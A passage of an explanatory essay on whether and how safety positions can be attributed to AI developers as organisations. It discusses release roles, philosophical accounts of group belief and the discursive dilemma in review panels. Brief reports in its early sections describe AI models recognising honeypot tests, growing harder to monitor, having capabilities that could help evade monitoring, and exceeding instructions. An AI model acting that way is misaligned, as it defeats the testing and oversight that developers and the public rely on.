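# Attributing safety positions and decisions to AI developers as organisations

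## The question, and who takes part in a release decision

To attribute a safety position to an AI developer is to say that the company itself, and not just someone who works there, holds a view about how dangerous its models are. A developer here is a company that trains and releases AI models, considered as an organisation and not as its staff. Journalists, officials and critics make such attributions daily, in sentences such as "OpenAI thinks the model is safe" or "Anthropic ignored the risk". Philosophers who study group belief discuss what could make these sentences true, and lawyers have their own rules about whose knowledge counts as a company's. Attribution is difficult in practice because researchers, reviewers and executives inside a developer often disagree.

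Mills (2026) described such a disagreement in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by the news site Axios on 24 November. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told her that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the most powerful models they had built. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models (the most capable of their time) for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some insiders thought researchers could still learn to control such models, while others doubted it and wanted training to stop. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

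Both companies replied. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had already delayed pre-training (the first, large-scale stage of training) for a recent model to allow more security work.

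That day, each company had a stated policy of caution, but neither had made known its position on the safety of its unreleased models, which its staff were debating. The employees' fears did not establish a company position. The two dozen sources, some of them outside the companies, were a small sample of two large workforces, and the word "many" did not show how many employees were worried. Even a majority of the staff might include nobody with a say in a release. The official replies did not establish a position either. OpenAI described a procedure and Anthropic a willingness to slow down, and an employee who thought the models unreleasable could have agreed with both. Neither company had released the models, but that could have been because it judged them unsafe or because it had not finished testing them. The story also did not divide neatly into worried staff and confident management,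 since Mills quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praising his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development.

Critics run into the same difficulty. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, an independent commentator published a long review of the company's safety evidence. One test used a honeypot, which is bait that a model can take only by overstepping its task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took the bait in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI offered the drop as evidence of better alignment, meaning that the model behaves more as its makers intend. The commentator argued instead that a model that never takes the bait has probably recognised the trap, and concluded that OpenAI did not understand this, but then conceded that "OpenAI contains multitudes" and that some of its people did understand.

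OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, supports the concession. Six days after publishing it, OpenAI amended the alignment section to explain that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Someone at the company knew this well enough to write it, though the critics may have contributed to the amendment. Whether OpenAI "understood" it on release day depends on whose understanding counts as the company's.

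### From the first test to the system card

Two kinds of public document are relevant to a release. The first is a safety framework, a developer's published rules for assessing severe risks and deciding what to do about them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and it sets capability thresholds called High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, for instance, if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development.

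A capability level describes what a model could do with the right tools and access, and Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity. The residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the developer has applied its safeguards, may be much smaller. Applying the word "sufficiently" also requires somebody's judgement, which no threshold can replace.

A developer may have more than one framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has chapters on when a risk is acceptable, reporting about models, and who is responsible for managing risk. OpenAI (2026) introduced it in May as an explanation of how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, and kept its older framework as the foundation.

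At the end of the process, the developer publishes a system card with the model, setting out the tests, their results and the safeguards. The Astra card opens with a seven-point overview, which includes the unwelcome finding that the model had become harder to monitor than its predecessor. The card also has a change log. On 22 September, for example, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark after finding that it had set up the test wrongly.

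Several groups work on a release between the framework and the card, starting with evaluators. Some evaluators are employees, and others work for outside bodies such as Irregular, a security company, or the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the British government. They know their own results better than anyone but may know little about the rest of the release. UK AISI examined how well people could monitor Astra through its written reasoning, but it had limited time and did not complete its tests of the model acting as an agent. It found capabilities that could help Astra evade monitoring and made no claim about how monitorable the model was overall. Normally, evaluators can report and argue but cannot hold a model back. A company can change that by making a test "blocking", which means a model must pass it before going further. OpenAI did this with alignment tests before internal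 use of Astra.

A team inside the company then writes a report on the results, using judgement to turn scores into classifications. Astra passed OpenAI's provisional thresholds on three of the four biological tests for the High level. The company suspected that two of those three tests had become too easy to tell models apart, but classed Astra as High as a precaution. For three new tests of the Critical level, OpenAI acknowledged that setting a threshold was difficult and relied in part on a survey of 14 outside experts. The report's writers do not decide what happens to the model, but they are among the few people who see all the results side by side, and they choose what the people above them will read first.

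Reviewers read the reports and advise on the release, but they don't make the decision. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* assigns this role to a Safety Advisory Group. The group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the residual risk, and recommends to the company's leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Such a group has the fullest view of the written case, though it relies mostly on what others report.

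An executive or a small group of executives decides. They have the recommendation and also know things that may not appear in any safety report, such as what a delay would cost and what governments want. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer. Executives can release a model to everyone, to selected customers or only to their own staff, or they can wait.

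The board of directors oversees the executives. It relies heavily on what they present to it, but it can question a decision or ask for more information. Its formal powers differ between companies.

Last, the company publishes the system card. The Astra card describes most of this chain when it states that an internal Safeguards Report informed the advisory group's recommendation and the leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The public gets a summary of that report, without details that might help attackers. Outsiders therefore know the least and usually find out last. An exception came on 18 August, more than two weeks before the release, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity.

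### Five things that pass for a company's view

Each stage of a release decision produces something that people may later quote as the company's view. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press story published in Japan Today, includes examples from nearly every stage.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
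|---|---|---|
| Finding | What a test or a research team reports about a model | The new version is more persistent in completing tasks. |
| Recommendation | What a reviewer or an advisory body says should happen, without power to impose it | "Hold the model until it exceeds its instructions less often." |
| Decision | The act of a person or body with authority to release, delay or restrict a model | OpenAI delays the release. |
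| Public statement | What someone tells the public on the company's behalf | The head of safety systems says the version "didn't quite meet the bar". |
| Position | A view on safety that one can correctly ascribe to the developer itself | OpenAI holds that GPT-6.1 Astra is not yet safe enough to release. |

The example of a recommendation is invented, since the story mentions researchers' concerns but no advice from a review body. The company's position is inferred, and the inference looks safe here because the concerns, the decision and the statement all support it. The exact position is still uncertain. The company may think a model that falls short of its standard is dangerous, or it may have set a standard much stricter than avoiding danger requires.

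Public statements need particular care because they often shorten the findings they repeat. On the day it released Astra, OpenAI published the system card and a shorter text, *Safety overview* (2026). Both state that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and both cite a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks in which Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. The amended card also has a sentence referring readers to the limits that evaluation awareness (a model's ability to tell that it is being tested) places on such results. A writer who quotes the overview will therefore attribute a slightly different view to OpenAI than one who quotes the card.

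Reports of "disagreement" inside or around a developer may concern any of the first four items in the table. People can differ over findings, for example. Irregular saw no successful attack by Astra on fully hardened targets, while OpenAI's experts saw the model break into the core of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. The targets and methods differed, so both accounts in the system card may be right, but each alone would give readers a different impression of the model.

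People can also accept every number and differ over the recommendation, because one reviewer thinks the remaining risk is small enough and another does not. If an executive overrules the recommendation, people who agreed on it can still disagree about the decision. They can also accept the decision but object to the statement. The commentator who reviewed Astra thought it was irresponsible to describe the model as so well aligned, but not to release it.

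The dispute that Mills reported mixes several of these. The statement that the models were hard to contain in internal tests is a finding. The call for the companies to stop releasing new models to the public is a recommendation, because it came from staff without the authority to order it. The fear that executives would put profit before safety concerned decisions that nobody had yet made. An employee could hold any one of these views without the other two, so a report that "the staff disagree with the company" is not very informative unless it specifies what they disagree about.

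### What depends on the answer

Most obviously, blame depends on who did what within the company. A company might be accused of ignoring a risk when its evaluators never tested for it, in which case whoever chose the tests is at fault. The evaluators may instead have found the risk, but it was left out of the report. Or an executive may have read the warning, weighed it and released the model anyway, in which case "accepted" is more accurate than "ignored". The same harm could follow in each case, but different people would be responsible and the company would need to fix different things.

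The question also matters for trust in commitments, because an outsider can rely on a promise only if it belongs to the company and survives the departure of the people who drafted it. OpenAI had once said that it would release no model presenting more than a "medium risk". In April 2025 it revised its framework and, as Fortune (2025) reported, would now consider releasing even a model of "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The earlier promise did belong to the company, in the sense that changing it took a published revision. But the company could make that revision on its own, so a reader who took the first version as a lasting fact about OpenAI would have been wrong.

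Predicting whether a developer will release its next model requires knowing whose judgement affects the decision, and by how much. Alarm among researchers is some evidence that a release may be delayed. It preceded the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra and, according to Japan Today, caused it. With GPT-5.6, however, pressure to go slowly came from the government, and even a thorough survey of OpenAI's staff would not have revealed it.

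## What it means for a group to believe something

Suppose a small developer's only staff are 40 researchers, a panel of five reviewers and a chief executive. All the researchers think the company's new model is unsafe to release. Three reviewers think it is safe enough and two think it is unsafe, so the panel recommends release. The chief executive has no opinion but signs a form declaring the model safe enough, and the company releases it.

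Whether this company believes its model is safe depends on what it takes for a group to believe something. Philosophers have proposed several definitions that give different answers in a case like this. Each definition lists conditions meant to be necessary and sufficient, so a critic can challenge it by describing a group that believes something without meeting the conditions, or one that meets them without having the belief. Much of the debate consists of such counterexamples, many of them about committees, university departments and tobacco companies.

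### Counting the members

On the summative account, a group believes a claim if and only if most or all of its members believe it. The account goes back to the British philosopher Anthony Quinton, who in the mid-1970s distinguished two kinds of statement about groups. Broncano-Berrocal's *Pluralistic Summativism about Group Belief* repeats his examples. "The French middle class is thrifty" means that most middle-class French people are careful with money. "The British aristocracy is hierarchically arranged" describes the aristocracy as a whole, not any individual aristocrat. Quinton thought that statements about a group's beliefs, like the one about thrift, describe its members.

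Quinton argues that groups depend on individuals at least as much as individuals depend on groups, and that people who ascribe a state of mind to a group are indirectly ascribing it to its members. He called such talk "plainly metaphorical" (quoted in Shokri 2025, *Group Belief*). If both premises hold, only the members' beliefs could make a statement that a group believes something true. The argument rests mainly on the second premise, because a group can depend entirely on its members and still have features that none of them has, as the aristocracy does.

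It is also unclear how many members count as "most". British voters chose to leave the European Union by 52 percent to 48, and people could reasonably disagree about whether "Brits believe the UK should leave" was true. Broncano-Berrocal therefore prefers the deliberately vague phrase "a significant percentage".

Margaret Gilbert argued in *Modelling collective belief* (1987) that the summative account does not fit what people ordinarily mean. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* gives the example of a philosophy department whose members all think that eating meat is immoral but keep quiet for fear of the others' reaction. It would be odd to say that the department holds this belief. A summativist can respond by also requiring common knowledge, so that most members must believe the claim and everyone in the group must know that they do.

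Gilbert answered by imagining two committees with the same members. In the encyclopedia's version, a company has one committee on the dress code and another on the phone system. Every member thinks spandex is unsuitable for the office and knows that the others think so too. The dress code committee believes that spandex is unsuitable, while the phone committee seems to have no view on it. Since the members' beliefs and their knowledge of each other's beliefs are the same in both committees, something else must explain the difference.

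Summativists can deny that there is a difference. On their view, the phone committee does believe that spandex is unsuitable, even though announcing it is not the committee's job, because what a group can believe depends on its members' minds and not on its remit. This is more plausible than it first sounds. If all the members knew that the building was on fire, the committee could not credibly claim not to know just because fires were outside its remit.

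The silent department case is not decisive either. Broncano-Berrocal describes a board whose members all find the chief executive obnoxious but hide it because they want promotion, and each assumes the others like him. A shareholder sends them a questionnaire and, from their answers, tells other shareholders that the board thinks he is obnoxious. That sounds true, although the directors have no common knowledge of their shared opinion. An anonymous staff survey at a developer might reveal a shared fear in the same way.

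### Agreeing on a view

Gilbert's own proposal, the joint acceptance account, is that a group believes a claim if and only if each member has openly expressed willingness to accept it together with the others, and everyone in the group knows this. Acceptance here means treating a claim as true for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. Shokri gives the example of two chess players who agree to use a captured black queen as a second white one. They play as if it were white, though neither believes it is.

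The main argument for the account is about groups that seem to believe something none of their members believes. In an example from Oxford University Press' *Group belief*, a philosophy department has to choose a graduate student and agrees that Jane Smith is the most qualified applicant. Nobody in the department believes this, but they all think she is the applicant the administration is most likely to approve. The department declares her the best, defends the choice to administrators and works hard to recruit her. The natural explanation is that the department believes she is the best. If so, a group can believe something that no member believes. The two committees were supposed to show that shared belief is not enough for group belief either. The department has openly agreed to let a view stand as its own and the phone committee has not, so Gilbert concludes that group belief consists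 in such an agreement.

The account also explains why colleagues may rebuke a member who contradicts the group's view in public without first saying "I personally believe". By joining the agreement, each member took on an obligation to the others that no member can cancel alone.

One can deny that the department's conduct shows that it holds the belief. The members want to fill the place, expect the administration to approve Jane Smith, and say whatever will get her admitted. That explains everything the department does, using only beliefs the members really have.

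### Telling a belief from a lie

Jennifer Lackey, a philosopher at Northwestern University, raised the best-known objection to joint acceptance in *Group Belief: Lessons from Lies and Bullshit*. Her central example is a slightly fictionalised Philip Morris. Schwengerer (2022), in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, sets out the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. To lie is to state something that one believes to be false, intending to deceive the listener about it.
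2. The directors of Philip Morris all believe that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer. For financial reasons they agree that the company's official position will be the opposite, and the company advertises accordingly.
3. If joint acceptance is group belief, the company now believes that smoking is harmless.
4. A company that publishes what it believes is not lying.
5. But Philip Morris is lying.
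6. Therefore joint acceptance is not group belief.

Schwengerer rejects the fifth step. He agrees that the company deserves blame, but he blames it for mishandling evidence. On one reading of the case, the company has the medical evidence and fails to adjust its belief. On another, only the individual directors have it, because the board has jointly accepted that no reliable studies exist, and the company lacks evidence it ought to have. Either way, the company holds an improper belief and states it sincerely.

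This explains why people blame the company, but it misdescribes what the directors did. They understood the evidence and didn't want smokers to understand it. Schwengerer also points out that, on the joint acceptance account, a group can still lie if it first agrees that smoking is harmful and then denies it. That makes the problem worse, because whether Philip Morris lied would then depend on which resolution its board happened to pass.

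A reviewer of Lackey's book *The Epistemology of Groups* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews attributes the problem to the control that joint acceptance gives a group over its beliefs. A group that can choose its beliefs can escape a charge of lying by choosing convenient ones. The reviewer adds that the objection does not defeat every theory that allows a group to believe what no member believes. For instance, Christian List and Philip Pettit's theory derives the group's view from the members' judgements by a rule, which the group may be unable to change at will.

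A defender of joint acceptance could also require members to regard the procedure behind their agreement as likely to reach the truth. This would correctly rule out the Philip Morris board. But it would also rule out the philosophy department if its members chose Jane Smith with the administration in mind, and the account would then no longer cover the example that made it attractive.

Lackey also objects that joint acceptance makes belief depend too much on circumstances. In an example discussed in *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021), most members of a group expect the horse Cisco to win a race and a minority expects Whiskey to win. With the race about to start, they all settle on Jasper, everyone's second choice. Given another hour, the majority would have persuaded the rest to back Cisco. Lackey thinks a group's belief should not vary in this way. This objection is weaker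 than the one about lying, because individuals also form different beliefs when they have to hurry. A review panel that reaches a hasty view before a launch may still believe it.

### Leaving it to the people in charge

Raimo Tuomela, a Finnish philosopher, thought that Gilbert's account suited reading groups and small committees better than corporations. IBM can believe that its profits have fallen without a worker on the assembly line ever having expressed a willingness to accept it. Gilbert has suggested that her account might apply to the board, with a convention that makes the board's belief the company's. Tuomela instead made such arrangements part of the definition. His positional account relies on operative members, people whose roles give them a part in settling what the group thinks or does. A group believes a claim if and only if it has operative members who meet these conditions:

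- Acting in their positions and under the group's system of authority, they jointly accept the claim, and they ought to go on accepting it.
- They mutually believe that they have done this.
- As a result, the other members, if properly informed, tend to accept the claim tacitly in their role as members, or at least ought to.
- The group as a whole mutually believes that this is so.

Tuomela argues from the observation that organisations divide their work and give some people authority over certain questions. When those people settle a question as part of their duties, the others have to act on the answer. The organisation then plans and speaks on that basis, whatever its members privately think, so the answer is the organisation's view.

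Broncano-Berrocal uses an imaginary example at the US Supreme Court to show the role of authority. The Chief Justice assigns an opinion to Justice Kagan, while Justice Scalia, who has no power to assign it, gives the same case to Justice Thomas. Both Kagan and Thomas publish, but only Kagan's text is the opinion of the Court. Counting the justices would not explain this difference, which depends on who had the authority to assign the opinion.

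One of Tuomela's own examples is awkward for his account. In it, the members of a communist party accept, in their official roles, that the capitalist countries will soon perish, though none of them personally believes it. According to Shokri, Tuomela held that the party does believe this, but called it "a spurious group belief". Shokri replies that a spurious belief is not a belief, and that the account cannot distinguish parties that believe their doctrine from parties that pretend to. Lackey's argument about lying also applies here, since the Philip Morris directors were operative members doing their jobs.

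Tuomela can answer that he never required sincerity. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, his "positional beliefs" are strictly speaking acceptances, and he has a separate category for beliefs that members share and know they share. The positional account then describes a view the organisation has committed itself to acting on. That is useful to know about a developer, but readers expect more when a newspaper reports that the company "believes" its model is safe.

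Dividing members into operative and non-operative may also be too crude for large organisations. According to *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, the World Health Organization may work through committees that receive reports from subcommittees, under strict rules about how to use them. A developer's review process can be structured similarly. Nobody in such a structure has to settle the whole question, and to tell what the organisation believes, one has to know the rules as well as the people. Peter French made this point about corporations in the 1970s.

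### What the people in charge actually believe

Lackey's own definition also refers to operative members but requires belief instead of acceptance. A group believes a claim if and only if a significant percentage of its operative members believe it, and the bases of those beliefs, taken together, do not substantially contradict one another. A basis is whatever a person's belief rests on, such as evidence or other beliefs.

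The condition about belief follows from the argument about lying. If the directors of Philip Morris believe that smoking kills, so does the company, and its advertisements are lies. Lackey also holds that people can authorise others to speak for them but not to believe for them, so an agreement or a signature cannot substitute for belief.

Her argument for the condition about bases has two premises, that evidence must be able to count for or against a group's belief and that the group must be able to use the belief when it plans what to do. Lackey imagines a department that unanimously calls one applicant the best. Half its members think she is a fine scholar, while the rest think she is a terrible one and want to ruin the department. Evidence that she is an excellent researcher would support the first half's belief and undermine the second half's. The two halves would also make different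 plans for her. Lackey concludes that the department has no belief about who is best.

*Believing is said of groups in many ways* uses the argument about lying against this condition. In its example, the eleven directors on a tobacco company's board have read the research and agree that smoking causes cancer. Six correctly remember that tobacco contains chemical A, which harms one tissue, and not chemical B. The other five misremember it as containing B, which harms a different tissue, and not A. The board then announces that smoking does not cause cancer. It is surely lying, but because the directors' reasons contradict each other, Lackey's definition implies that the board does not believe smoking causes cancer and so cannot be lying.

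Lackey could reply that all eleven also share a simpler basis, namely that the research found a link with cancer. That reply would work for this example, but not for one in which the directors had read different studies. Alternatively, she could say that the board is guilty of bullshit in the philosophical sense of speaking without regard for the truth. That description doesn't seem to fit eleven people who all know that their announcement is false.

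It is also hard to say when reasons conflict enough to matter. Broncano-Berrocal describes three pupils who measure the angles of an equilateral triangle. One correctly gets 60 degrees for each angle, another gets 61 and the third gets 62, but all three conclude that the angles are equal. Although their measurements contradict each other, it would be strange to deny that the group believes the triangle is equilateral.

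The Notre Dame reviewer raises the same problem for a group whose members have compatible reasons. A group of national security advisers agree that a country is stable, some mainly because of its economy and others mainly because of its politics. On Lackey's account, the group should count as believing this. But if the economy collapses, it is as unclear as in the divided department whether the group's belief has lost its support. Reviewers at a developer will often be in this situation. One may trust a model because it failed the dangerous tasks and another because its safeguards worked, so a successful attack on the safeguards would weaken only the second reviewer's trust.

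### Reading belief from conduct, or denying it

Interpretivists start from a group's conduct rather than its members' attitudes, and hold that the group believes whatever best explains and predicts that conduct. Deborah Tollefsen has defended a view of this kind about organisations, building on Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) summarises Dennett's version as the view that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" as an agent with beliefs and desires is such an agent. Interpretivists conclude that many companies and governments have beliefs, because they are predictable in this way.

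The view accounts for beliefs that are built into an organisation's rules. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* gives the example of a university that pays women less and promotes them less often, though few people in it think women's work is worth less. Treating the university as if it held that belief would help predict its next round of promotions. Similarly, the way someone once designed a developer's tests might lead it to act for years on the assumption that misuse matters more than loss of control.

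The same conduct usually fits several combinations of belief and desire, which makes interpretation difficult. A tobacco company may sell cigarettes because it believes them harmless, or because it believes them deadly and wants the money. Interpretivists can respond by looking at more of the company's conduct. If it thought cigarettes harmless, for example, it would have no reason to hide its own research. But sometimes two interpretations still fit all the evidence. List also notes that many people will find Dennett's approach too dependent on the interpreter. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) reports List's own view that suitably organised groups really are agents, because we cannot make sense of their behaviour otherwise.

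Sceptics think all this takes a figure of speech too seriously. Fourie describes the position of Manuel Velasquez, who argues that beliefs and intentions literally exist only in conscious minds. Corporations have no such minds, so on his view they have beliefs only in an "as-if" sense, by analogy or because the law treats them as having beliefs. Quinton also called talk of group minds metaphorical, but he thought it conveyed truths about the members. A thorough sceptic would say that "the Federal Reserve believes that interest rates should stay low" may be useful but is literally false.

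The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two main replies to sceptics. First, people hold companies literally responsible for what they do, which seems to presuppose that companies literally have intentions. Second, ascribing beliefs to groups helps to explain and predict their actions, which would be surprising if the ascriptions were simply false. Neither reply is conclusive, because a court can fine a company while only treating it as if it had intentions, and false theories sometimes predict well. But even if the sceptics are right, some as-if statements about a developer are apt and others are misleading, and a sceptic who tried to tell them apart would soon need something like the definitions above.

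A milder sceptic holds that groups accept claims but never believe them. On this view, Gilbert and Tuomela described something real but were wrong to call it belief. Gilbert's *Belief and acceptance as features of groups* defends her terminology by arguing that the term "collective acceptance" better fits something else.

### Forty researchers, five reviewers and a signature

The table shows how each view applies to the developer described at the start, assuming that the reviewers and the chief executive are the operative members and that all five reviewers accept the result of their vote.

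| View | Does the company believe the model is safe enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summative | No, it believes the model unsafe | 42 of the 46 members think it unsafe |
| Joint acceptance | It has no belief | The researchers never agreed to let "safe enough" stand as the company's view |
| Positional | Yes | The panel and the chief executive accepted the claim in their official roles |
| Lackey's | Unclear | Three of the six operative members believe it, and their reasons may conflict |
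| Interpretivist | Probably | The release and the signed form make sense if the company believes it |
| Sceptical | No | Only the people in the company have beliefs |

Much of the disagreement comes from whose opinions are counted. If the company also employed 954 people with no opinion about the model, only 42 of its 1,000 members (about 4 percent) would think it unsafe, and on the summative account the company would have no belief about the model's safety. Broncano-Berrocal considers a version of summativism in which some opinions carry more weight than others. Suppose each researcher's opinion counts once and each reviewer's counts *w* times. The total for "unsafe" is then 40 + 2*w* and the total for "safe enough" is 3*w*, so "safe enough" wins only if *w* is greater than 40. Someone who says this company thinks its model safe, as a summary of opinion, is implicitly giving one reviewer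 more weight than 40 researchers combined.

Gilbert would judge the case differently if the researchers had agreed, when they joined the company, to let the panel settle such questions. They would then be party to the company's belief that the model is safe, while privately thinking it dangerous.

The two accounts still differ on which attitude matters. Suppose the chief executive privately came to think the model unsafe but signed anyway. On the positional account nothing would change, because the signature would still express acceptance. On Lackey's account the case for "safe enough" would weaken, because the operative members would be split three to three. If the chief executive were the only operative member, the company would believe the model unsafe while declaring it safe, and the declaration would be a lie if it were intended to deceive. If the chief executive were the only operative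 member but had no opinion, as in the original case, the company would have no belief about the model's safety. The form might then be bullshit, though a chief executive who relied on the panel in good faith has shown some regard for the truth.

On Lackey's account, it also matters why the three favourable reviewers reached their view. If one thinks that the model cannot carry out a cyberattack, and the others think that it can but that the safeguards would stop it, they contradict each other about the model. The company may then have no belief, even if half of the operative members is a large enough share. This disagreement makes no difference on the other accounts, though anyone deciding how much to trust the panel would want to know about it.

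Shokri offers another account, on which a group believes a claim if and only if a sufficient majority of its members believe that the claim holds given considerations that come from the group, and are mutually aware of this. A researcher might think the model unsafe and also think that, given the company's safety framework, it is safe enough. If most of the staff thought this and knew it of each other, the company would believe the model safe enough even though 42 people in it personally disagreed. This is familiar in organisations, where people often apply standards they would not have chosen. But "safe enough given our framework" is a weaker claim than "safe enough", and a report that the company "thinks the model is safe" would leave out the condition.

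### No view, or more than one

The verdicts may conflict partly because "the company" does not always refer to the same thing. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* compares two sentences about Russia. "In 1916, Russia believed that Rasputin was dishonest" is about the population. "Russia believed that Germany's demands at Brest-Litovsk would be milder" is about the Bolshevik government, and could be true even if most Russians expected harsh demands. Similarly, "the developer thought the model was unsafe" might describe the staff, the review panel or whoever signed the release. The commentator who wrote that "OpenAI contains multitudes" made a similar point.

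On this pluralist view, no single definition is correct for every purpose. The essay applies the idea to punishment. A fine is appropriate if most of the board believed what the company denied, because it reduces the shareholders' wealth and they will put pressure on the board. If the company's procedures produced the false view, changing the procedures makes more sense. For the invented developer, a regulator worried about a careless signature would look at the chief executive, and one worried that reviewers do not listen to researchers would look at how the panel works.

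Pluralism lets people choose whichever sense of group belief suits them when they refer only to the company as a whole. The company can say that it believed the model was safe, and its critics can say that it knew better. This problem mostly disappears when they name the part of the company they mean, because others can check a claim such as "the panel thought the model safe by three votes to two".

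Sometimes a company has no view, which is different from internal disagreement. Nobody with a relevant role may have considered the question, or those people may have considered it and be waiting for more tests. In the invented case, the research staff and the panel have reached opposite conclusions, and the person who decides has not reached one. It would be accurate to say that the company released the model on a divided recommendation, against the unanimous opinion of its researchers. "The company thought the model was safe" would be true on some of the definitions, but it would hide the disagreement.

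On the pluralist answer, the company must still stand by its form. It declared there, in its own name, that the model was safe enough, and a customer who relied on that could fairly object if the company later explained that only three of its reviewers ever thought so.

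## How consistent individual judgements combine into an inconsistent whole

The members of a review panel usually have to answer several connected questions before the panel recommends anything about a release. Suppose a model may ship if and only if its tests were sound and its safeguards suffice. Three reviewers all accept this rule and vote as follows.

| Reviewer | Were the tests sound? | Do the safeguards suffice? | May the model ship? |
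|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A panel of three agrees that a model may be released if, and only if, its tests are trustworthy and its safeguards are strong enough. A thinks the model meets both conditions and supports release. B trusts the tests but thinks the safeguards are too weak, and C trusts the safeguards but not the tests, so both oppose release. If the panel adopts the majority's answer to every question, it holds that the model meets both conditions for release and also that it may not be released. This is a discursive dilemma, in which majority votes on connected questions contradict each other although every voter is consistent.

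The contradiction arises because different majorities accept the two conditions. A and B trust the tests, A and C trust the safeguards, and only A belongs to both majorities. Outsiders can therefore misjudge the panel even when they report its members' views accurately. If the company held the model back, a critic could truthfully report that most reviewers trusted the tests and most trusted the safeguards, and suspect a hidden motive. If the company released it, another critic could also truthfully report that most reviewers opposed release. If "most" means more than half, the summative account of group belief implies that the panel has contradictory beliefs.

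### From the courtroom to the review panel

Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. In *Unpacking the Court*, Kornhauser and Sager (1986) argued that if each judge decides consistently from case to case, so will the court. But they found that the court's decisions may be incoherent even if each judge's are coherent, because judges may disagree about what makes a body of law coherent.

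The paradox can arise within a single case. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, take a breach-of-contract example from Kornhauser and Sager. A defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only the contract, and the third accepts only the breach. If the court counts votes on liability, the defendant wins by two to one. If it counts votes on each issue and combines the results, the defendant loses. Kornhauser and Sager, in *The One and the Many*, called this the "doctrinal paradox" and regretted that an unconsidered choice of voting method could settle a case. They later observed in *The Many as One* (2004) that the paradox causes similar problems in politics.

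List and Pettit showed that this inconsistency can affect any group that has to give reasons for its decisions, such as a promotions committee or a political party. In one of their examples, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition and accepts the other two. Every condition therefore passes by two votes to one, although all three employees oppose giving up the pay rise.

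The inconsistency could be more extreme for a developer with a long checklist. If ten reviewers each doubted a different one of ten release conditions, every condition would pass by nine votes to one, yet no reviewer would favour release.

How often this happens depends on how opinions are distributed. If each of three reviewers were equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views on tests and safeguards, independently of the others, the dilemma would arise in 6 of the 64 possible cases, or about 9 percent. It is probably rarer on a real panel with two conditions, because much of the evidence about safeguards comes from tests, so a reviewer who distrusts the tests will often distrust the safeguards too.

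### Why no voting rule avoids it

One might hope that a better rule than majority voting would solve the problem. List and Pettit proved that no rule can do so while meeting a short list of conditions. Three of these concern how the rule treats the members and the questions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of members' judgements, provided that each member's own judgements are rational in the sense given below.
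- **Anonymity:** the result stays the same if members exchange their sets of judgements, so nobody's opinion has special weight.
- **Systematicity:** the group's answer on a claim depends only on who accepts that claim, and depends on it in the same way for every claim.

The others define what it is for a set of judgements, whether a member's or the group's, to be rational:

- **Completeness:** for every claim under consideration, the set includes either the claim or its negation.
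- **Consistency:** the set never includes both a claim and its negation.
- **Deductive closure:** the set includes every claim under consideration that follows logically from others in the set.

The theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate claims and their conjunction. On the panel, "the model may ship" is the conjunction, because everyone agrees that the model may ship exactly when both conditions hold.

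The proof uses three claims that have equal support but cannot all be true. A and B accept that the tests were sound, A and C accept that the safeguards suffice, and B and C accept that the model may not ship. Anonymity means that only the number of supporters matters, and systematicity means that equal numbers must produce the same answer whatever the claim is about. Each claim has two supporters, so the rule must accept all three or reject all three.

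The panel cannot consistently accept all three of the propositions "the tests were sound", "the safeguards are sufficient" and "the model may not ship", because the first two together imply that the model may ship. It cannot consistently reject all three either. If it rejects "the model may not ship", completeness requires it to accept that the model may ship, which implies that the tests were sound. But the panel has already rejected that proposition.

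This argument doesn't depend on how many votes are needed to win, so it also applies to a rule requiring two-thirds. It extends to larger odd-numbered panels by adding reviewers in pairs, one accepting both conditions and the other rejecting both, which keeps support for the three claims equal. On an even-numbered panel, a tie over whether the model may ship is enough, because the rule must then accept both answers or neither.

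Systematicity is the easiest condition to question, and List and Pettit acknowledge that it is demanding. A panel that treats the soundness of the tests as a reason for or against release already gives the two questions different roles, so it may see no point in settling both by the same rule. But if it drops this condition, it has to decide which questions take priority.

### What each way out costs

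List and Pettit classify the ways to avoid the inconsistency by the condition each one drops. These methods lead to different verdicts for the panel of A, B and C.

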